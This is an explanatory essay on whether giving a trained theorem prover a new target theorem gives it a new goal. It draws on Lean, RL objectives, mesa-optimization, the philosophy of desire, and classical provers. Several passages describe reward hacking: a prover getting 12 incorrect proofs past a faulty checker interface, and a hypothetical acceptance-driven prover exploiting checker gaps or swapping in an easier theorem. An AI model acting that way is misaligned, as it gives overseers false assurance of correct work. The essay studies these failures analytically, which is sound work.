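# Whether changing the target theorem counts as editing a prover's goal

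## What a learned prover is given and what it is trained to do

An automated theorem prover is a program that takes a mathematical statement and tries to output a proof of it. In many recent provers, a neural network writes the proof, and a second program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects it by fixed rules. Whoever runs the prover picks the statement, called the target theorem, and can replace it in a second. Replacing it may not give the prover a new goal, because the prover may have the same goal for every statement, or no goal.

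Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, trained a prover with about a billion parameters and published one of the proofs it found along the way. The target theorem was that for every complex number x,

$$x^2 + 49 = (x + 7i)(x - 7i).$$

The prover returned a proof of thirty steps, which a clean-up routine cut to three: move everything to one side, multiply out, and simplify the numbers. The checker accepted the proof, and the training loop went on to other statements from a stock of 96,967. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of replacing the target theorem after a network has finished training. The network wrote a proof when given an identity about cosines from the 1963 International Mathematical Olympiad. When given a divisibility problem from the 1992 olympiad and asked to plan first, it wrote a plan and a different proof. Only the input text changed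 between the two problems, while the network's weights, the numbers set by training, stayed the same.

### Lean, tactics and "sorry"

Both provers write in Lean, a programming language in which people state theorems and prove them in a form a computer can check. Most Lean proofs consist of tactics, short commands that each carry out a step of reasoning. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a very small example, which is to show that b = a, given two natural numbers a and b and the hypothesis that a = b. A single tactic that reverses the hypothesis proves this. Bigger theorems split into several statements. To prove that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, one can separate the cases where each number is zero or not, which takes a single line and leaves four statements to prove.

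In Lean, a *goal* is a statement still to be proved, together with the assumptions available for proving it. According to *Tactic Proofs* in The Lean Language Reference, a tactic either fails or replaces a goal with a list of subgoals, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The tactics build a proof object, which a small core program called the kernel checks. A bug in a tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message but can't get a false theorem past the kernel.

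A Lean user who has a statement but no proof writes "sorry" where the proof should go. Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* describes it as a temporary placeholder. It closes any goal, and Lean issues a warning. A user can therefore pose a problem to a prover by writing the theorem with "sorry" underneath and asking for the same file back without it. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, posed 353 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős in this form, and their AI agent solved nine.

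The returned file must keep the original theorem, because a checker that only looked for errors would accept a proof of some other theorem. Axiom Math's checking tool, *verify_proof*, takes both the original statement and the candidate proof. In one example from its documentation, the target is 2 = 2 and the submitted file proves 1 = 1. The proof is valid, but the tool rejects it because it doesn't prove the target theorem.

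### The training objective

Write T for the target theorem and p for a candidate proof. Let V(T, p) be 1 if the checker accepts p as a proof of T, and 0 otherwise. A network with weights θ, given T, produces each possible p with some probability π_θ(p | T). Training on a collection D of statements tries to raise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid T)}\big[\,V(T, p)\,\big].$$

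J is the average acceptance rate over many repetitions of drawing a statement from D, sampling a proof from the network, and recording 1 if the proof is accepted and 0 if it is not. If D held three equally likely statements and the network proved them in 90, 50 and 10 percent of its attempts, J would be 0.5. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) also uses a dataset of statements, proofs sampled from the model, and a reward of 1 when the proof proves the statement.

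In practice the training loop estimates J from samples. Ren and colleagues took 256 theorems at a time, had the network write 32 proofs of each, and gave each proof a 1 or a 0. Their algorithm scores each proof against the other attempts at the same theorem. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gives a version in which the score is the proof's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of 32 proofs pass, each pass scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes proofs like the passing ones more probable and proofs like the failing ones less probable. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, the rewards don't differ, so the network learns nothing from that theorem. Ren and colleagues therefore chose theorems that were hard for the network but that it could still prove.

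Some systems use rewards other than a plain 1 or 0. Kripner and Straka's reward is minus the depth of the finished proof, which favours short proofs. Kim and Yun score each tactic in a failed proof separately, depending on where Lean finds the first error.

In all of these systems, the training loop supplies T to the network, and the reward depends on what the network does with it. This is clearest in group scoring, which only ranks proofs of T against other proofs of T. Training never rewards the network for receiving one theorem instead of another. So a high J doesn't show what a prover would do if it could influence its target, for instance whether it would exchange T for an easier theorem that the checker would also accept (the swap test).

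Replacing T with a new theorem T′ after training does not change θ. AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), is a partial exception, because it can continue training for a single hard problem. The replacement does not change V either, since the checker still runs the same rules, but it does change which texts count as a success. V is the same function of two arguments before and after, but V(T, ·) and V(T′, ·) are different functions of p, and a proof that scores 1 on one will generally score 0 on the other. Much of the disagreement about the prover's goal is about whether the network contains a counterpart to the two-argument function, to the function with the theorem held fixed, or to neither.

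### What "goal" refers to

Lean's technical sense of "goal" is the easiest to set aside, because a Lean goal is a record of something unproved. It remains in an unfinished file whether or not anyone is working on it. A tactic can split one goal into four without giving the prover any new motives. A new target theorem always creates a new goal in Lean's sense, but we can't infer from this what the prover pursues.

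People also call J the goal when they say that the prover's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. J is the training objective, the quantity that training raised, and the network itself need not pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. Its example is a bottle cap. The designer searched through possible shapes for one that holds water in, and the cap holds water in without searching for anything. A trained network may be like the cap, or it may run its own search, ranking possible outputs by some internal criterion. A network's learned drive is whatever it pursues from run to run, if it pursues anything.

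The drive can differ from the objective that produced it, mainly because training scores outputs and not the reasons behind them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same reward, so the reward can't distinguish between them. Their behaviour differs only in a maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere. Training can also favour an internal criterion that takes little computation and usually goes along with reward over the objective itself, much as people evolved hunger instead of a direct concern for spreading their genes. Once training stops, J has no further influence, and the weights alone determine what the network does with an input.

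For a prover it is easy to list drives that training would hardly tell apart:

- prove the statement in the prompt
- get the checker to accept something
- bring the list of open goals down to zero

Any of these leads to a proof of T if the checker is sound and compares statements, but they can lead to different results if the checker is faulty. Kripner and Straka's checker was faulty at first because the interface between their prover and Lean did not pass each step to the kernel. The prover found 12 incorrect proofs that the interface accepted. One of them "proved" that x = 47/24 from two equations about an invertible function, using a step that Lean itself rejects.

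This episode doesn't establish that the prover has a drive toward acceptance. The prover tries tactics until the interface reports that no goals remain, and any such procedure will run into holes in the interface whatever the network behind it pursues, even if it pursues nothing. The episode does show that being accepted by the checker and being a proof are different conditions, and that V tracks acceptance.

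### Three readings of a new theorem

On the *retargeting reading*, a new target theorem gives the prover a new goal. The best argument for this starts from how varied the theorems are. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose a training process has a total amount P of optimization to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs its own way of acting. It can spend everything on tuning responses, which gives each task a share of P/N. Or it can spend f(x) on building a network that does an amount x of searching for itself, at run time, on whatever task it meets. Each task then benefits from

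$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero while x keeps its full value, so varied tasks, such as a corpus of nearly 97,000 theorems, favour networks that search. If a network does search for a proof, its criterion for keeping or dropping candidates has to involve T, since a step that helps with the cosine identity is no use for the divisibility problem. Replacing T therefore changes the ranking of every candidate. A defender of this reading can fairly ask what else a goal could be, besides the thing that candidates are ranked by.

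On the *fixed-drive reading*, the prover's goal stays the same and the theorem is only an input to it. If someone writes down a statement for the first time a year after training ends, the weights contain no trace of it. Yet the prover starts work on it at once, so whatever makes it do so was already in place and also made it work on the previous statement. One standing drive, such as producing accepted proofs, explains both runs, and the theorem determines what an accepted proof would have to look like this time. Hubinger and colleagues allow for such an arrangement when they distinguish information that training builds into a system's objective from information that arrives through its input. They mean information about the training objective itself, so applying the distinction to theorems is a small extension of their point. The retargeting side replies that what was already in place was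 a capacity to take on goals, which isn't itself a goal.

Both of these readings assume that the network pursues something. On the *heuristics reading* it doesn't. It has only learned responses to statements, and "goal" refers only to Lean's bookkeeping. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that for many models of the day training would do most of the optimization and leave "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". NanoProof's output fits that picture fairly well. Of the thirty steps in its proof about x² + 49, twenty-seven were unnecessary, and many of them just reordered a sum or moved a minus sign. In one typical run the clean-up routine shortened 59 percent of all proofs longer than one tactic, and 18 percent of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal that the search had already passed through. This looks like a network that has learned useful local responses, inside a search that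 its programmers wrote by hand. The search does aim at T, because the programmers put T at its root, but that isn't evidence for or against a *learned* drive. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that building search in by hand reduces the benefit of learning it.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is harder to explain as a collection of heuristics, since it can write a whole proof in one pass with no search program around it. On the 1992 problem, it first worked out that a quotient could only be 1, 2 or 3, went through the cases in turn, caught several of its own mistakes, and then translated the argument into Lean. However, its cosine proof includes a redundant step showing that cos(2π/7) equals cos(2π/7). Neither proof shows whether the model searches or relies on learned heuristics, because a model that searches can be clumsy, and a large enough stock of learned responses can look like a plan.

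The difference between the two readings may never matter to someone who only wants theorems proved, but it matters for control. If the retargeting reading is right, whoever controls the theorem statement controls the system's goal. If the fixed-drive reading is right, the choice of theorem determines only what satisfies the drive under present conditions, not the drive itself. A prover whose drive is to have its proofs accepted will prove T as long as that is the easiest way to gain acceptance, but exploiting a gap in the checker would satisfy the drive just as well.

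## A mathematician given a new problem: three ways of wanting a proof

Suppose a research institute tells its mathematicians what to prove. On Monday the director gives them a conjecture about prime numbers. On Tuesday, before anyone has got far, the director replaces it with one about colouring graphs. Whether a trained network wants anything is an open question, but people do want things, so it is easier to see how changing the problem affects what they want.

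Three mathematicians work for different reasons. Paula earns a fee for every proof that the institute's referees accept, and has no other interest in mathematics. Enzo enjoys solving whatever problems people set him and would do it unpaid. Clara has cared about the prime conjecture since she was a student. On Monday afternoon all three are trying to prove the same statement, and someone who watched only that afternoon couldn't tell their motives apart.

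### Means, instances and things wanted for themselves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) distinguishes three kinds of desire. An *intrinsic* desire is for something at least partly for its own sake, an *instrumental* desire is for something as a means to something else, and a *realizer* desire is for something that would count as an instance of what the person wants. The entry's example is someone who wants to resist the urge to yell at a drunken reveller outside. If the person worries that the reveller will throw rocks at the window, keeping quiet is a means of preventing that. If the person wants to be civil and tolerant, keeping quiet is itself civil behaviour. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, makes much the same distinction with the term "constitutive end", using the example of a two-mile run, which is a means to health and is itself aerobic exercise.

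On Monday, then, Clara's desire to prove the prime conjecture is intrinsic and Paula's is instrumental. Enzo's is a realizer desire, since proving it would be an instance of the problem-solving he enjoys.

Intrinsic desire is the hardest of these to define. Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* treats intrinsic desires as a natural kind, brain states that commonly cause impulses to act but also affect feeling, attention and learning. On their account, Clara's desire is more than a tendency to work on prime numbers. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that there may be more than one kind. Some intrinsic desires may come from the brain's reward system, and others from judgements about what would be best, even if it is unrewarding. Clara could have either kind, and either could outlast the director's change of mind.

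Derived desires are easier to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person who wants q and concludes that p would make q more likely, or would be an instance of q, will automatically come to want p. The new desire is stronger the more the person wants q and the more useful p seems. On Tuesday Paula learns that the prime conjecture no longer earns a fee and the graph conjecture does. Her desire to prove the prime conjecture fades, she comes to want to prove the graph conjecture instead, and she wants money as much as before. Enzo changes in the same way, except that he wants the pleasure of solving rather than money. Clara still wants what she wanted on Monday. If she works on graphs to keep her job, she has gained an instrumental desire without losing the intrinsic one.

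So Paula has a new goal on Tuesday if "goal" means the derived desire, but not if it means the standing desire it comes from. "Standing" here means lasting. Philosophers also use it more narrowly, for a desire that is having no effect at the moment, and some of them think such desires are only dispositions to generate real ones. The retargeting side similarly replies that what the prover had all along was a capacity to take on goals. The encyclopedia's answer is that standing desires explain things, such as why a new tin of tea catches the eye of someone who likes trying new teas. Enzo might likewise pick up a puzzle that a stranger has left on a train. A mere capacity to take on problems wouldn't explain why he goes looking for them.

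### Some problem or other, or this one

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, pointed out that "I want a sloop" can mean two things. There may be a certain sloop that I want, which is the *relational* sense. Or I may only want relief from not having one, and then any sloop will do, which is the *notional* sense. In logical notation the difference lies in where the quantifier ∃x ("there is an x such that") stands. For Paula, with Set(x) meaning that the director has set x, the relational and notional versions are

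$$\exists x\,\big(\text{Set}(x) \wedge \text{Paula wishes that she proves } x\big)$$

$$\text{Paula wishes that } \exists x\,\big(\text{Set}(x) \wedge \text{she proves } x\big).$$

The relational and notional versions are both true of her on both days. The relational version is true because of the prime conjecture on Monday and the graph conjecture on Tuesday, while the notional version describes the same wish throughout.

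Quine found the relational version troublesome. In his example, Ralph suspects that a man in a brown hat is a spy and is sure that a man he once saw at the beach isn't, without knowing that they are the same man. It is unclear whether Ralph believes *of that man* that he is a spy, and Quine extends the difficulty to wishing and striving. The same difficulty can arise for theorems. Suppose that Tuesday's problem is the prime conjecture in unfamiliar notation, and Clara doesn't recognise it. She wants to prove it under one description and is indifferent to it under the other, so whether the director has changed her target depends on whether her target is a statement or a description of one.

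Cohen (2008) raises a different objection, that Quine uses two senses of "want" to explain what looks like a difference in quantifier scope. If the difference is one of scope, Paula and Clara want in the same sense of the word, and only what they want differs.

Moral philosophers use a similar distinction to discuss changes of mind. In *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, Lillehammer (1997) sets out Michael Smith's argument about a voter who has always supported the libertarians. A friend persuades the voter that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and the voter's motivation changes to match. One explanation is that the voter has a standing *de dicto* desire to do what is right, meaning that rightness is part of the content of the desire. The voter still wants to do whatever is right, and only the belief about what that is has changed. A *de re* desire to do what is right is a desire for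 a particular act that is right, or that the person believes is right, and the person need not want it because it is right. Smith thinks that the de dicto desire makes a fetish of rightness, and that a husband who saves his wife only because it is right doesn't care about her in the proper way.

As Lillehammer notes, the de dicto desire in this argument has to be universal. A desire that there be *some* right act that one performs would lapse after a single good deed. The same goes for the notional formula above, since one proof would satisfy it for good. Enzo's standing desire is better written as

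$$\text{Enzo wishes that } \forall x\,\big(\text{Set}(x) \rightarrow \text{he proves } x\big),$$

where ∀x means "for every x". On the fixed-drive reading a prover is like this, with the prompt in the place of the voter's belief.

Lillehammer rejects the charge of fetishism, arguing that a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband is no fetishist if only a general wish to do right keeps her from an affair. More important for provers, Lillehammer says that a new moral belief can sometimes directly cause a new *underived* desire, one that does not come from a general desire. That would be the human counterpart of the retargeting reading. The voter's behaviour on election day fits either explanation. One person may also have both kinds of desire, which *Why De Dicto Desires Are Fetishistic* says Smith's opponents allow.

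There may be a third reading. Howard (2021), in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*, imagines Jules, who craves any burger with pineapple and hibiscus sauce. Only Big Kahuna burgers have both, so Jules wants a Big Kahuna burger, though no particular one, and without thinking of them by that name. Enzo might similarly crave a certain kind of slow, surprising argument, which every problem from the director has called for so far. He would seem to want to solve whatever people set him until the director set something tedious. A network could likewise be driven toward texts with features that accepted proofs usually share, without representing proofs or checkers as such. Howard admits that the account of when such a reading is true rests on controversial assumptions, but the possibility of wanting a kind of thing without having the concept of it doesn't depend on them.

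### The verbal part of the dispute

Whether Paula's wish to prove the graph conjecture counts as a desire depends partly on what a theory of desire is for. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008) asks whether someone who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one desires to eat it. In ordinary speech, we would say they do. A theory on which satisfying people's desires is good for them cannot count this as a desire, while a theory meant to explain behaviour can count it as one or not. Finlay (2023), in *Motivation to the Means*, argues that the desire for an end is enough to explain motivation toward the means, because this motivation is part of desiring the end. If Finlay is right, Paula's desire for money and her belief about what earns it are enough to explain why she works on graphs.

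Two people can therefore agree about the fee, Paula's beliefs and everything she will do this week, and still disagree about whether she has a new goal. To that extent, they disagree only about what the word "goal" means. The same is true of people who defend the retargeting and fixed-drive readings of a prover, if they expect it to behave the same way in every circumstance.

### Where the three behave differently

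Often, though, they should expect different behaviour, and psychologists have a way to look for it. Batson and Shaw (1991) observe that someone may help a suffering person only to relieve their own distress. In-Mind's *Altruism*, a magazine article on helping experiments, describes testing for this by varying how easily the onlooker can leave. People who want relief for themselves should help less when leaving is easy, but people who want the suffering to end should not. The method looks for a situation in which different acts best serve the two possible goals. Three such situations can be tried on the mathematicians.

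| | The director replaces the conjecture | A stranger proves it first | An easier problem earns the same credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paula (fee) | Switches at once | Stops, or submits the stranger's proof if the referees will pay for it | Takes the easier problem |
| Enzo (solving what people set him) | Switches at once | May solve it anyway, like a crossword that others have finished | Takes it if the director sets it |
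| Clara (this conjecture) | Goes on with it in her own time | Is pleased or disappointed, depending on what exactly she wanted | Refuses |

Replacing the conjecture distinguishes Clara from Paula and Enzo, but not those two from each other. A prover that starts on a new theorem as soon as it gets one could be like Paula or Enzo, or it could want nothing.

Clara's reaction to the stranger's proof depends on what exactly she wanted, which we can't tell from her behaviour on Monday. If she only wanted the conjecture proved, she now has what she wanted. The blog post *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009) distinguishes two other forms her desire could take. A *conjunctive* desire is for two things together. If she wanted the conjecture to be proved and to be the one who proved it, the stranger has thwarted her desire. A *conditional* desire is for one thing provided that another holds. If she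 wanted to prove the conjecture provided that it was still open, her desire has lapsed without being satisfied or thwarted.

The offer of an easier problem is the most informative of the three. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* says that mere instruments are replaceable, so Paula should swap a conjecture that might take a year for one that takes an afternoon. Clara is closer to the mourner in *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love*, who can't replace the person who died the way one can replace a lost book with another copy.

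It matters to Enzo who swaps the problem. If the director offers an easier one, that becomes the problem Enzo has to solve, and he loses nothing by taking it. But if careless referees would pass a proof of an easier theorem with a similar name, Paula has a reason to submit one, provided she is unlikely to get caught. Enzo has no such reason, because he would not have solved the problem the director set. If all he enjoys is solving, whoever chose the problem, then either theorem will do, and he can choose between them on smaller considerations. Schmidtz describes a choice of this kind between running and using an exercise bike, which depends on knees, time and noise. Enzo might well reject an easy theorem because it is less fun.

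Offering the mathematicians an easier problem is a form of the swap test. The test has a formal version for policies that take a goal as input, and some trained provers have in effect undergone it by altering their own theorems. Even with people, the results need careful interpretation. Paula may refuse the easier problem because she fears losing her contract. Someone who wants the fee *for this conjecture* will also refuse, without caring about the conjecture purely for its own sake, because conjunctive and conditional desires also block substitution.

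The answer can also change over time. Schmidtz separates the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it later. In his example, Kate becomes a surgeon because she wants a career and comes to value surgery for itself. Similarly, after two years on a problem she took for the money, Paula might turn down an easier one. Stopping the fee would show whether she had changed, because an end valued only as a means loses its point once the further end is gone.

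### Four questions for other systems

We can't ask provers and other programs about their motives the way we can ask colleagues, but four questions apply to the programs as well as to the mathematicians.

1. *Where is the target held?* For Paula and Enzo the director's instruction fixes it. For Clara it is part of what she cares about, so a new instruction doesn't remove it.
2. *What stays fixed when the target changes?* In Paula it is the wish for money. In a program it might be the weights, a search procedure or a rule for scoring proofs, and whether any of these amounts to a drive needs a separate argument.
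3. *Would the system swap its target for an easier one?* This bears most directly on whether the target matters to it or only what the target brings.
4. *Does skill carry over to the new target?* Someone who had memorised a proof of the prime conjecture would be brilliant on Monday and helpless on Tuesday, and nobody would need to mention a goal to explain either day.

If the system's skill carries over to a new theorem, what it learned works with many different targets. This counts against the simplest heuristics reading, in which the system has a stock of responses, each tied to one statement. But the transfer doesn't reveal a motive, because Paula, Enzo and Clara could all apply the same techniques to the graph conjecture and prove it equally fast if they tried.

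## Two classical provers: the theorem as an assumption and the theorem as a goal

Before neural networks were trained to prove theorems, people wrote every rule of an automated prover by hand, so anyone can read the code to see what such a program does with its target theorem. Two kinds of classical prover, refutation provers and backward chainers, can prove the same theorems from the same premises but use the target in quite different ways.

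### Proving by refutation

A refutation prover assumes that the target is false and looks for a contradiction. If the premises can't all be true while the target is false, the target follows from them. The method has four steps.

1. Negate the target.
2. Turn the premises and the negated target into *clauses*. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which has to be true. "P implies Q" becomes ¬P ∨ Q, meaning "not P, or Q".
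3. Infer new clauses from pairs of old ones.
4. Stop on reaching the *empty clause*, which has no alternatives left and so can't be true.

The usual rule for the third step is resolution, which Alan Robinson published in 1965:

$$\frac{A \vee F \qquad \neg A \vee G}{F \vee G}$$

If A is false, the clause on the left requires F, and if A is true, the clause on the right requires G, so F or G must hold. When the two clauses are just A and ¬A, the result is the empty clause.

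Prover9 lets a user list the target theorem under the heading "goals", but it then negates the formula and adds it to the list of premises. Prover9 Manual's *Goals and Denials* (2009) calls the heading "syntactic sugar", a convenience for whoever types the input. Prover9 Manual's *Prover9 Input Files* (2009) gives an example with the premises that all men are mortal and that George is a man. The user can either list "George is mortal" as a goal or add "George is not mortal" to the premises. Prover9 turns both files into the same three clauses before the search starts.

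Bonacina (2022) points out in *Set of Support, Demodulation, Paramodulation* that converting a problem to clauses loses the distinction between the premises and the thing to prove. Some input languages lack this distinction from the start. Reger and Suda (2018) note in *Incremental Solving with Vampire* that SMT-LIB, a standard language for a related family of solvers, has no concept of a goal, so its users have to state the negated target as another assertion.

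The Prover9 Manual's *The Inference Loop* (2009) describes the search as a short loop whose steps don't refer to the target theorem. The program stores clauses it has yet to select in a list called "sos" and those it has already selected in a list called "usable". It repeatedly moves one clause from sos to usable, infers new clauses from it and the other usable ones, and adds them to sos. It stops when it finds a contradiction, when sos is empty, or when time or memory runs out.

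### One clause changes

Take the premises P, "P implies Q" and R, and let the target be Q. The program starts with four clauses:

$$P, \qquad \neg P \vee Q, \qquad R, \qquad \neg Q.$$

If the user changes the target to R, the last clause becomes ¬R and the other three stay as they were. The table follows a bare version of the loop that always takes the oldest waiting clause and simplifies nothing. (Prover9 chooses more cleverly and simplifies a great deal.)

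| Clause taken up | New clause when the target is Q | New clause when the target is R |
|---|---|---|
| P | none | none |
| ¬P ∨ Q | Q | Q |
| R | none | none |
| the negated target | ¬P | the empty clause |
| Q | the empty clause | (already finished) |

Both runs use the same rule and stop on the same condition. The target has no influence on the first three steps, which are identical in both runs. The program infers Q even in the run for R, where Q is useless.

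A user can also give Prover9 several goals in one run, and it treats them as alternatives, so a proof of any one counts. If the user lists Q and then R and asks for a single proof, the bare loop reaches the contradiction between R and ¬R first and stops without proving Q. By default Prover9 would go on to look for a proof of Q, but only because a setting raises the number of proofs it looks for when the clauses are this simple. This resembles the swap test only weakly, since the user and not the program supplied the easier theorem, but nothing in the loop gives priority to the harder one.

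### Keeping a list of goals

A backward chainer starts from the target and works back to the premises. It keeps a list of goals, much like the list of pending goals that Lean's tactics work on. At each step it picks a goal, finds a premise whose conclusion matches, and replaces the goal with that premise's conditions. A premise without conditions removes the goal. When the list is empty, the program has proved the target.

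With the same three premises, the target Q takes two steps and the target R takes one:

$$[Q] \;\to\; [P] \;\to\; [\;]$$

$$[R] \;\to\; [\;]$$

The target determines what the program does from the first step on. In the run for R, the program never uses "P implies Q", because R doesn't match its conclusion, Q.

Both kinds of search can use the same premise. In *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, Kowalski (1988) recalls Carl Hewitt's explanation that "A if B" can act as several procedures. One is "to show A, show B", which is how the backward chainer uses "P implies Q". Another is "given B, assert A", which is how the refutation loop used that premise to infer Q from P.

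Both provers stop on a condition that never changes, a contradiction for the refutation prover and an empty list for the backward chainer. So a new theorem need not count as a new goal for the backward chainer and only a new assumption for the refutation prover. Someone who favours the fixed-drive reading could say that the backward chainer always pursues an empty list and that the theorem only determines what is on the list at the start. Someone who favours the retargeting reading could say that finding a contradiction among clauses that include ¬Q is a different task from finding one among clauses that include ¬R. Any search program that works on many theorems needs a general test for being finished, so a constant test is little evidence for either reading.

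Kowalski (2014), in *History of Logic Programming*, observes that the steps of a backward chainer have two interpretations. The list [Q] can stand for the task of showing Q or for the assumption that Q is false. Under the second interpretation, the run is a refutation. Replacing Q with P is a resolution step from ¬Q and ¬P ∨ Q to ¬P, and the empty list is the empty clause. So it can be true of the same run both that the program holds the target as a goal and that it holds the target's negation as an assumption.

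Apart from their labels, the two provers differ in how the target affects the search. Every step of the backward chainer comes from the target, whereas the bare refutation loop may spend most of its time deriving consequences of the premises. Kowalski describes an extreme form, hyper-resolution, which reasons forward from the axioms, "ignoring the theorem until it generates it, as if by accident".

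Someone who only types in theorems and reads the answers can't see any of this. Both programs prove Q and R and fail to prove an unrelated statement S. Their answers can differ because of search order. Prolog, a programming language built on backward chaining, follows one proof attempt to its end before trying another. If its first rule for P is "P if P", it will replace P with P forever, even if P itself is the next premise. The refutation loop finds the proof, and so would a backward chainer that alternated between attempts.

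### When the premises contradict each other

A more informative difference appears if someone adds ¬P to the premises by mistake. Let the target be S, which none of the premises mentions. The refutation prover now has the clauses

$$P, \qquad \neg P \vee Q, \qquad R, \qquad \neg P, \qquad \neg S.$$

The bare loop processes the first three clauses, selects ¬P, combines it with P and reaches the empty clause. It stops before taking ¬S off the waiting list, so the user would have got the same proof with any target.

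The prover is behaving correctly, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including S. But this is rarely what the user wanted to know, so people who build provers have ways to mark proofs that rest only on contradictory premises. TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, a standard set of labels for provers' results, includes "ContradictoryAxioms" as well as "Theorem". Both labels are strictly correct here, because "Theorem" requires the target to hold in every situation where all the premises are true, and there are no such situations. Reger and Suda propose tagging the clause that comes from the target and passing the tag on to everything inferred from it. An empty clause with the tag is then a proof of that target, while one without it shows that the premises are inconsistent on their own.

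A simple backward chainer wouldn't prove S. Its premises all have the form "this, if those", so the closest it can get to ¬P is a rule such as "false if P". No premise has S as its conclusion, and no rule leads the search from S to "false", so the program stops with S still on its list of goals. The two provers give different answers to the same question because only the other prover can complete a proof without using the target.

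### Tying the search to the target

Refutation provers can close most of this gap with a restriction called the *set-of-support strategy*. *Efficiency and completeness of the set of support strategy in theorem proving* (Wos, Robinson and Carson, 1965) describes it. The user puts the clauses from the negated target in the set of support and leaves out the clauses from the premises. The program may combine two clauses only if at least one is in the set, so it never combines two premises with each other. Every clause it infers joins the set.

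The purpose was to save work by avoiding irrelevant inferences. Wos and Robinson (1968), in *Paramodulation and Set of Support*, name the large number of such inferences as one of the main problems in theorem proving. Premises from an established mathematical theory are presumably consistent, so reasoning from them alone will never produce a contradiction.

In the original example, with the target R, the strategy rules out the pointless inference of Q. The only available step combines ¬R with R, which finishes the proof. With the target Q, the program goes from ¬Q to ¬P to the empty clause, matching the backward chainer's steps from [Q] to [P] to the empty list. The target is still a negated clause and the stopping condition is still the empty clause, but every inference now depends on the target.

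With the contradictory premises P and ¬P and the target S, the strategy keeps the search relevant to the target by forbidding the program to combine P with ¬P. Since ¬S has nothing to combine with, the program stops without a proof. Normally that would mean that the clauses are consistent, but here they are not. Wos and Robinson's guarantee that the strategy will find a refutation whenever one exists covers only cases where the clauses outside the set of support are consistent, so the strategy can miss a contradiction among the premises.

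The list a clause starts on can determine whether the restriction is in force. Prover9's "sos" is short for "set of support", but in the ordinary input format the premises start on that list along with the negated target. Bonacina notes that the restriction then has no effect, because every clause counts as supported. If the premises start on the "usable" list instead, the same loop carries out the set-of-support strategy. Another Prover9 setting, "restrict_denials", works in the opposite direction. It bars clauses made up entirely of negations, such as ¬Q, from the main inference rules, so the program has to reason forward from the premises until it reaches something that cancels ¬Q.

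Prover9 can hold ¬Q in the same form throughout, whether ¬Q guides the whole search or hardly any of it. So asking where a system holds its target, one of the four questions from the mathematicians' case, isn't enough to establish how much the target guides the search.

### Programs without a learned drive

An obvious reply is that none of these programs learned anything. Programmers chose the rules and the stopping condition, and it would be odd to say that Prover9 wants contradictions. The retargeting and fixed-drive readings are about what a trained network pursues, so comparing two hand-written search procedures may have no bearing on them.

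The reply is right about drives. The comparison doesn't make it more likely that a trained prover has one, or that it resembles Prover9 more than a backward chainer. But it does undermine two quick arguments about trained provers. The first is that a network must have adopted the new theorem as its goal, because it promptly starts trying to prove whatever theorem it gets. Prover9 does this too, and in the bare loop the theorem may have no influence until the last step. The second is that the network must have a single standing goal, because every successful run ends the same way, with an accepted proof. The backward chainer's successful runs also end this way, although the target governs every step.

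Better evidence would come from inside the network, such as whether its intermediate steps depend on the target, or from unusual inputs on which the possible arrangements give different results. Contradictory premises are one such input, and they can show how closely a prover's search depends on its target. But if a Lean theorem has contradictory hypotheses, a proof that derives the contradiction is valid, and the checker will accept it. A prover whose only goal was to prove S would be right to use that proof, so using it doesn't show that the prover lacks that goal.

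## Goal-conditioned policies: when the goal is part of the input

Programmers decided how Prover9 uses its target theorem, whereas a trained network has to learn how to use its target during training. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning studies this case most directly. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes to collect more of them. Its *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), also takes a description of a goal g as input.

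The reward r(s, g) also depends on the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the simplest case, where the reward is 1 if the agent is in the goal state and 0 otherwise. The reward can also be graded, for instance by how well a camera image matches a sentence describing the goal. The environment works the same way whatever the goal is.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) cites Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work as an early case of agents that learn to pursue many goals instead of one. In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value functions. A value function predicts how much reward an agent will collect from a given state. A universal one also takes the goal as input, so a single network can make predictions for many goals.

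Such networks were hard to train, because an agent that rarely reaches its goal rarely earns a reward to learn from. Hindsight relabelling, from 2017, addresses this problem. As *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (2019) describes it, the training program replaces the goal the agent missed with one it did reach. If a robot was sent to the kitchen but ended up in the hall, the attempt becomes a successful example of going to the hall, and the network learns from it which actions lead there.

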